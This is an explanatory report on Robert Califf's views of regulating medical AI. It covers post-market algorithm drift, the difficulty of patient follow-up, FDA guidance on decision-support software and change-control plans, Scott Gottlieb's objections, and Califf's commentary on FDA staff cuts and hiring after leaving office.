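Califf's main argument was that a drug stays the same after approval, while an algorithm's accuracy can change, which is called drift. At the HLTH health technology conference in October 2024, he called what happens before an AI product reaches the market "relatively insignificant" compared with what happens after (Southwick, 2024, *FDA commissioner talks about AI, drug shortages, and rethinking everything*).

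The algorithms the FDA clears for reading medical images are generally locked, so they stay as they were when the agency reviewed them. Califf sometimes spoke as if they rewrote themselves, telling NPR that AI algorithms "are changing every day." A locked algorithm's performance can still drift. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted in HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight*, gave the example of a hospital that buys a new scanner or upgrades the old one's software. The new images differ from those the algorithm learned from, so it may make more mistakes. A change in the patients can have the same effect. Califf's conclusion that hospitals need to keep validating algorithms where they are used therefore holds for locked algorithms too.

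To measure how well an algorithm works, a hospital has to know what happened to the patients. Suppose an algorithm predicts who will have a stroke in the next year, and it flags 40 of the 50 patients who go on to have one, or 80 percent. The hospital called the flagged patients back for appointments, so it learns of 36 of their 40 strokes. The 10 patients the algorithm missed had no reason to return, and the hospital learns of only four of their strokes. Its records then show that the algorithm flagged 36 of 40 stroke patients, or 90 percent. The algorithm looks better than it is because most of the strokes missing from the records are ones it failed to predict.

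Eugene Stead had tried to solve this problem at Duke by insisting on lifelong follow-up. In March 2024 Califf told the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, that no US health system could systematically do the necessary monitoring after a patient left the hospital. In *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf* (2024), he blamed the lack of a national system for following patients from one provider to another. He told HealthExec that "culture and data hoarding" stood in the way. When he wanted to know how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, he said, he found it quicker to call Israel, which keeps its health data in one place.

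Follow-up matters most for software that predicts events months or years away. A hospital can check within days whether software that looks for bleeding on a brain scan was right, often by asking a radiologist to read the same scan. Close to 80 percent of the clinical algorithms the FDA has cleared are for imaging, according to HealthExec.

Monitoring also can't show that patients do better because their doctors have an algorithm's predictions, even if it shows that the predictions are accurate. Califf knew this question well from Duke, and answering it would usually take a randomized trial.

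### Who would do the checking?

Califf did not think the FDA could monitor medical AI alone. He told NPR that the agency "couldn't possibly hire enough people," and at HLTH he estimated that it would have to be two to three times larger to monitor everything in AI. He compared the task to food safety, where an FDA inspector may visit a farm only once in five years and the farmer is expected to follow the rules in between. He wanted health systems and professional groups to evaluate medical algorithms constantly. The comparison is weakened by the FDA's limited authority over how a hospital uses software it has bought, since farmers are bound by FDA rules even between visits.

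Hospitals were not ready either. At HLTH, Califf said he did not know of "a single health system" in the country that could validate AI. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* describes a partial counterexample in Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centers in the Midwest. A committee there vets every new AI product, and a data team validates it before anyone uses it. But David Newman, a chief medical officer at Sanford, said the work takes a great deal of staff time, still relies on outside studies, and is hardly sustainable for smaller systems. Sanford's example shows that a large system can check an algorithm at the start, but not that it can meet Califf's harder demand to keep checking with complete follow-up.

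The coalition proposed a network of "assurance labs," independent of the companies whose products they tested. The labs would validate algorithms on data from a range of patients in a region, report the results in a standard format like a nutrition label, and evaluate performance over time. Califf told the coalition that the FDA was considering such a network. The network would spare small hospitals much of the validation work, but some local checking would still be needed because a lab's data may not match a hospital's patients and scanners.

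He also worried about what hospitals would check for when evaluating AI. In the March speech he said he was hearing that they chose AI based on whether it improved their finances, whereas the FDA judges effectiveness by patients' health. At HLTH he said that separating profitable patients from unprofitable ones "seems to be the biggest use of AI right now in American healthcare." He gave no figures for this claim, which is much stronger than the one he made in March.

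### The JAMA paper

Califf and two FDA colleagues, Haider Warraich and Troy Tazbaz, set out the position at length in the medical journal JAMA. Their paper, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), appeared online in October 2024 and in print the following January. They reported that the FDA had authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices. According to RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*, the FDA authorized the first in 1995, and submissions had risen tenfold since 2020.

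They mainly proposed monitoring each product throughout its life, with repeated checks wherever it is used. They compared the information a health system would need to the monitoring of a patient in intensive care. They also wanted developers to be open about how they used AI before a product reached the market, regulators to coordinate across countries and industries, and evaluations to focus on patients' health rather than financial returns. Small companies and universities would need ways to meet these demands, since large technology firms have far more money and computing power.

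In a separate section of the paper on large language models, the three officials warned that even a model that only summarizes a doctor's notes can add a diagnosis that nobody discussed during the visit. The FDA had not yet authorized a large language model, MedTech Dive reported. The officials did not want to burden clinicians with checking every summary, and called for better tools to assess the models where they are used.

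They conceded that the "scale of effort" needed for repeated evaluation "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme" and that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped for it. A pilot program for approving software more flexibly had suggested that the FDA might need new powers from Congress. The paper is clearer about what should happen than about who would pay for it or who could compel hospitals to take part.

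### What the FDA issued under him

Most of the FDA's policy on AI is guidance, which explains how the agency reads the law but does not bind companies. In September 2022 the FDA issued final guidance on the Cures Act's exemption for decision support. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough thought, especially when a doctor has little time. It generally considered software a device if it was meant for urgent decisions or gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options.

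The FDA then issued draft guidance on planned changes to algorithms in April 2023. It issued the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024. For example, a company that plans to retrain its algorithm on images from a new scanner describes the change in its application, along with how it will test the new version and what effect the change could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change later without applying again. This lets the company correct drift quickly, but only after someone has noticed it.

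In November 2024, a new FDA advisory committee on digital health held its first meeting, a two-day session on generative AI, which produces text or images. In January 2025, two weeks before Califf left, the FDA published two draft guidance documents. In one, it recommended what companies should submit for an AI-enabled device and how they should manage the device from design to maintenance. The other covered AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. To write it, the FDA drew on more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016 and on a workshop convened by Duke's health policy institute.

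### Gottlieb's objection

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in February 2025 that the 2022 guidance went too far. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) wrote that much of AI's value will come from tools inside the electronic medical record that combine scans, laboratory results and notes to find what a doctor would miss. Under the guidance, a tool could count as a device just because it could combine these sources. He feared that companies would leave the best features out of their record systems to avoid a costly review, and that the whole record system might even count as a device. He wanted the FDA to allow these tools onto the market without premarket review if they met its criteria for design and validation and left the decision to the doctor. The FDA would then study how they performed.

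Gottlieb's fear about the whole record system is a weaker argument than his worry about missing features, because the Cures Act bars the FDA from regulating a product's exempt functions just because another function is a device. MedTech Dive noted that he also had an interest in the matter as a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, a medical AI company.

The best argument for the FDA's policy is in the act itself, which exempts software only if doctors can review the basis for its advice and need not rely primarily on it. Gottlieb described tools so comprehensive that clinicians are likely to accept their analyses in full. A doctor who does that is relying on the software, regardless of how it is labeled. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, told Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, that the FDA should oversee all AI tools used in care because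 so little is known about how they affect doctors' decisions. He added that companies would benefit from the trust that a review creates.

Gottlieb and Califf both wanted evidence from actual use, but they differed over how much the FDA should require beforehand. Gottlieb later proposed that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

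### What still stands in late 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 decision support guidance with a looser version, which Commissioner Marty Makary said would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called unusual for changes of this size. The FDA now eases enforcement for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The new guidance still warns of automation bias. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, expects the change to bring more generative AI to the bedside, and fears that it could increase that bias and leave new doctors less skilled.

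The guidance on planned changes remains in effect, and the FDA reissued it as final in August 2025. The January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, and also plans a first draft on generative AI. These priorities cover devices, so they do not show what will happen to the draft on drugs. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices, and received more than 500 comments. Its questions were largely those that Califf's officials had raised in 2024.

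### Are doctor and computer "always better" together?

Califf told NPR that for important decisions, AI should inform the clinician, who should then decide. A person can notice things about a patient that a computer doesn't easily pick up, while a computer doesn't get tired or distracted. He said that in his 40 years working on the subject, combining the two had been "always better," provided "the rules of the road are right."

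His own group's research supports only half of this claim. In the 1989 Duke study, a doctor and a statistical model together did better than the doctor alone, but not better than the model alone. In the 1987 study, interns learned nothing measurable from the models' estimates, but this is less direct evidence because they were tested without the model.

In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors worked through written cases that required decisions about a patient's care. Half could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. It scored 0.9 points higher, but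 the confidence interval ran from 9 points in its favor to about 7 in the doctors' favor, so either could have a real advantage.

AI may not even help doctors do better than they would unaided. Gottlieb cited an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating doctors, but giving them access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He partly blamed the chatbot's separation from the medical record. Califf's condition about the rules of the road could explain such a result, but it also makes his claim hard to disprove, since anyone can blame the wrong rules when the combination of doctor and AI fails.

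Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4, which makes it harder for a doctor working from a written case to add anything. The doctors in both the 1989 study and the 2025 trial worked only from paper or a screen, so neither tested Califf's main reason for leaving the decision to a person, which is that a doctor may learn something by meeting the patient.

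## What has he said about AI and the FDA since leaving office?

Califf left the FDA on January 20, 2025, and returned to Duke, where he teaches in the Department of Medicine and works with the DCRI again, according to the North Carolina Biotechnology Center's *Former FDA Commissioner Califf*. A 2026 speaker biography from DIA, an association for people who work in drug development, lists him as an adjunct professor and a practicing cardiologist. It includes no current company post, though speaker biographies don't have to disclose financial ties. His promise to Senator Warren still keeps him from taking pay from drug and device companies he dealt with as commissioner. He also writes a Substack newsletter, *Califf's Commentary*, which has more than 1,000 subscribers.

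His public remarks on AI in these two years are almost all about health care. He has said little about dangers from AI in other fields.

### Standards from the FDA, checks by hospitals

In early 2025 Califf went to Silicon Valley to accept an award from the Precision Medicine World Conference. According to MedCity News' *"Precision Med Has Evolved as Badly As I Expected" And Other Takeaways*, he repeated his warning from office that algorithms drift after they go on sale and that no US health system he knew of had the tools to keep checking them. He still recommended "local recurrent validation," or near-continuous testing in each hospital.

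Califf also said he would let computers adjust drug doses for people with weak kidneys, who need smaller doses of some drugs. Doctors judge the dose from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and he said that those relying on memory still get it wrong. "Let's let machines do the things that machines do better," he said, and let people concentrate on oversight and on dealing with patients. That goes slightly further than his view in office that AI should inform a clinician, who then decides. But a doctor or pharmacist can quickly check the computer's answer against published dosing rules, so the example doesn't address models whose reasoning nobody can follow.

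In March 2025, after an AI summit at Cornell, Califf told POLITICO (2025) that the FDA should oversee the standards for medical AI and that health systems should do most of the work of applying them. He held much the same view in office, when he was willing to let companies and others help write the rules as long as the FDA had the final say, according to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight At FDA Will Require Continuous Algorithm Validation, Califf Says*.

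Following up on patients was still the main obstacle. Califf asked POLITICO's reporter to imagine that doctors at New York University (NYU) use an algorithm on a patient who later dies at Cornell's hospital. The Cures Act now lets a doctor get one patient's records from both places, but nobody compiles the records of all the patients, so NYU would not learn that the algorithm had been wrong. If it had marked 1,000 people as low risk and 30 of them died in other hospitals, a doctor looking up one record at a time would have no reason to look for those 30. Califf said the obstacle was not technological.

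A little over 100 days after leaving office, he spoke at a seminar in North Carolina for people who handle drug and device companies' dealings with regulators. He asked who would set the standards for deciding whether an AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and said the FDA needed to be involved. He also wanted regulators to have a way to examine a drug's value before approval, although drug prices are largely outside the FDA's authority. He hoped AI and better use of data would help companies succeed with more of their drugs and make the drugs more affordable. Companies could succeed with more drugs without lowering prices, since nothing obliges them to pass on their savings.

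### "Way too much about the money"

At an event in Manhattan in September 2025, Califf said, when asked, that AI in health care was overhyped. "I hear way too much about the money," he said, adding that he was not hearing much about human values. Aguilar (2025), in *Fresh data on hospital AI use & Califf dishes on tech*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, quoted him saying "almost all of the technology" went into improving the finances of health care organizations and medical product companies. He had made this complaint more mildly while in office.

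Survey data in the same newsletter partly support him. In 2024, 71 percent of the hospitals surveyed used predictive AI in their medical record software, up from 66 percent a year earlier, and its use for billing had grown sharply. These figures don't show that nearly all hospital AI is about money.

The term "self-regulation" was a change of emphasis. Califf again used food safety as his model, and called for guiding principles under which health systems would regulate themselves, since they are accountable for their patients' care. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about money, because a hospital that buys AI to improve its finances has little reason to pay for a study of whether the AI harms patients, and even less reason to publish the results.

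More than sixty experts at a JAMA summit also found that hospitals and developers have little motivation to carry out rigorous evaluations or share them, according to *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025). They suggested federal incentives like those that once encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records. These would make Califf's proposal more realistic, because hospitals would no longer have to act against their own financial interests.

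The summit's report also quotes Califf's warning about validation. In the survey Aguilar cited, 66 percent of hospitals had a committee to evaluate AI, but a committee can vet a product before the hospital buys it and not follow patients afterwards.

Califf also predicted in September that the federal government would soon announce "more deregulation in this area." Less than four months later, the FDA loosened its guidance on decision support software.

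### Are clinical trials too slow for AI?

In an interview for SiriusXM's *Doctor Radio Reports*, Califf called AI a valuable tool but said medicine still needs clinical trials to make sure treatments work. Experts at the JAMA summit thought conventional trials were a poor fit for AI itself. A developer can update an algorithm for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) every week, and a generative model can change daily, so the version a trial tested may no longer be in use when the trial ends.

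They recommended trials embedded in routine care and rapid A/B tests, in which a computer randomly assigns people to different versions of a tool. Both can keep the random assignment Califf valued in trials, and they resemble his hope at Duke that doctors would randomize patients as part of ordinary care. Randomizing is also easier with software than with drugs, since a hospital can switch on an alert in half its wards. However, a quick test can only measure quick results, such as whether doctors respond to the alert, and not whether more patients are alive after three years.

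Others would give randomized trials less prominence. In Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026), one interviewee with FDA experience said that medical training biases doctors by placing these trials alone at the top of a "hierarchy of evidence." The FDA has been rapidly accepting more evidence from health records and wearable devices. Califf's experience with the Duke Databank's unreliable treatment comparisons is a good reason for caution.

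### AI assistants at the FDA

In September 2026, Califf told a conference of the regulatory professionals' society RAPS in Charlotte, North Carolina, that regulations "need an update" and predicted that AI assistants would be used in regulatory work, according to RAPS's *Convergence*. The assistants were a newer theme for him, since in office he had talked mostly about AI in hospitals and clinics. They were already partly in use, as the FDA had launched Elsa, a generative AI tool for staff across the agency, in June 2025.

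Califf and his colleagues had warned in their JAMA paper that a model summarizing a doctor's notes can add a diagnosis that nobody discussed. A model summarizing a drug application could likewise add an invented finding and mislead the reviewer.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, has made much bolder claims for medical AI. On September 29, 2026, he said it could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Physicians objected (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). Kennedy's example also exposes a gap in Califf's proposal, which relies on health systems to check AI tools. When a patient asks a chatbot for a second opinion at home, no hospital has validated the chatbot or will follow up with the patient to find out whether it was right. Handler makes a similar point about mental health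 chatbots, which can reach millions of people without anyone having to prove they are safe.

By late 2026 the FDA had lighter rules for decision support and had chosen its first deputy commissioner of technology and AI, Seehafer (Craven, *Recon*, 2026). But it had no permanent commissioner. Marty Makary, whom the Senate had confirmed by 56 votes to 44 (Axios, 2025), resigned on May 12, and President Trump withdrew his next nominee in November (*Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner*, Inquisitr, 2026). Sara Brenner, a former FDA official and an ally of Kennedy, was about to become acting commissioner, and some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026).

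### The staff cuts

In the spring of 2025, Kennedy's department set out to cut 3,500 positions at the FDA. With voluntary departures and cuts at other agencies, the department would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, according to AJMC (2025), a medical journal's news service. The administration said its goal was greater efficiency.

Makary has separately argued that the FDA should treat new drugs and devices, including those for Alzheimer's disease, type 1 diabetes and cancer, with the urgency it once brought to the first HIV treatments, according to RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly* (2026). Delay harms patients who have no good treatment, but cutting staff will not make reviews faster unless the people who left were doing unnecessary work or AI can do their work.

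Califf warned at the Silicon Valley conference that the cuts would cause delays. Drug and device companies pay the FDA user fees, and the agency commits to reviewing their products on a timeline. He recalled that the fees came about because the FDA had been too slow. If enough people left, he said, the delays would return no matter what the law required.

Califf himself says this has mostly not happened. In *Federal Service* (2026), a newsletter post of November 4, he wrote that the FDA had lost several thousand employees but was still meeting most of its user-fee targets, and that "fundamental decision-making is intact." He credited the staff who remained.

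He thinks the damage is in work that gets less public attention. Companies have lost the advice that experienced FDA staff used to give them during product development, and the agency has fewer people for inspections and postmarket work, which was already underfunded. This is plausible but hard to check, because advice that was never given, unlike a missed deadline, leaves no record. Califf offered no figures for the harm. The loss of postmarket staff matters most for medical AI, if he is right that the main risks appear after a product goes on sale.

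He also objected to how the administration made the cuts. Soon after it took office, former FDA employees wrote him that they had been fired by an anonymous message from DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which led the administration's cost-cutting. Many had received excellent performance reviews, and most had accepted lower pay to work for the government.

### Hiring and performance

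Califf does not want to restore the old personnel system. In his post of November 17, 2026, he wrote that it had "significant deficiencies" during both his terms, though he thought DOGE's approach was worse. At a retreat in his second term, the heads of the government's health agencies discussed what stopped them from working well and named the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, as the top obstacle.

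Under the ordinary rules, each job had to fit an existing category, and the categories did not match fast-changing fields of science. Qualified people outside government had trouble finding job postings. Managers often waited a long time for a list of candidates who lacked key qualifications, and then had to justify choosing one. Hiring took so long that strong candidates frequently gave up and took private-sector jobs.

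The Cures Act's special hiring authority freed the FDA from much of this, but at first only when it hired scientists to evaluate drugs and devices. The food and tobacco programs stayed under the old rules until Congress extended the authority to them near the end of Califf's second term, so he could compare the two systems within one agency. That comparison makes his case for the authority more convincing than a before-and-after comparison would, although he gave no hiring times and the programs recruit different kinds of experts.

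Managers also struggled to deal with poor performers. The process took so long that they often "sidelined" the person instead, who kept a good title and salary but had few real duties while colleagues did the work. Managers had few ways to reward good performers apart from public award ceremonies. In the annual survey of federal employees, which the Trump administration has discontinued, the FDA ranked near the top for morale, but its staff complained year after year about rewards, pay and hiring.

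The FDA was paying sidelined employees who did little, which gives some support to the administration's argument about waste. It does not justify the way DOGE fired people. An agency has to identify sidelined employees before it can remove them, and Califf says many of those dismissed were doing important work.

Congress gave the FDA its hiring authority, and Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. In *What can—and will—the new Congress do on healthcare?* (Faust, 2026), Califf named reversing the Medicaid cuts and saving rural hospitals as the two most achievable critical issues. He also thought major improvements to the clinical research system were possible. In his November 17 post, he promised a longer post within weeks on what he hopes will happen to the FDA after the election.
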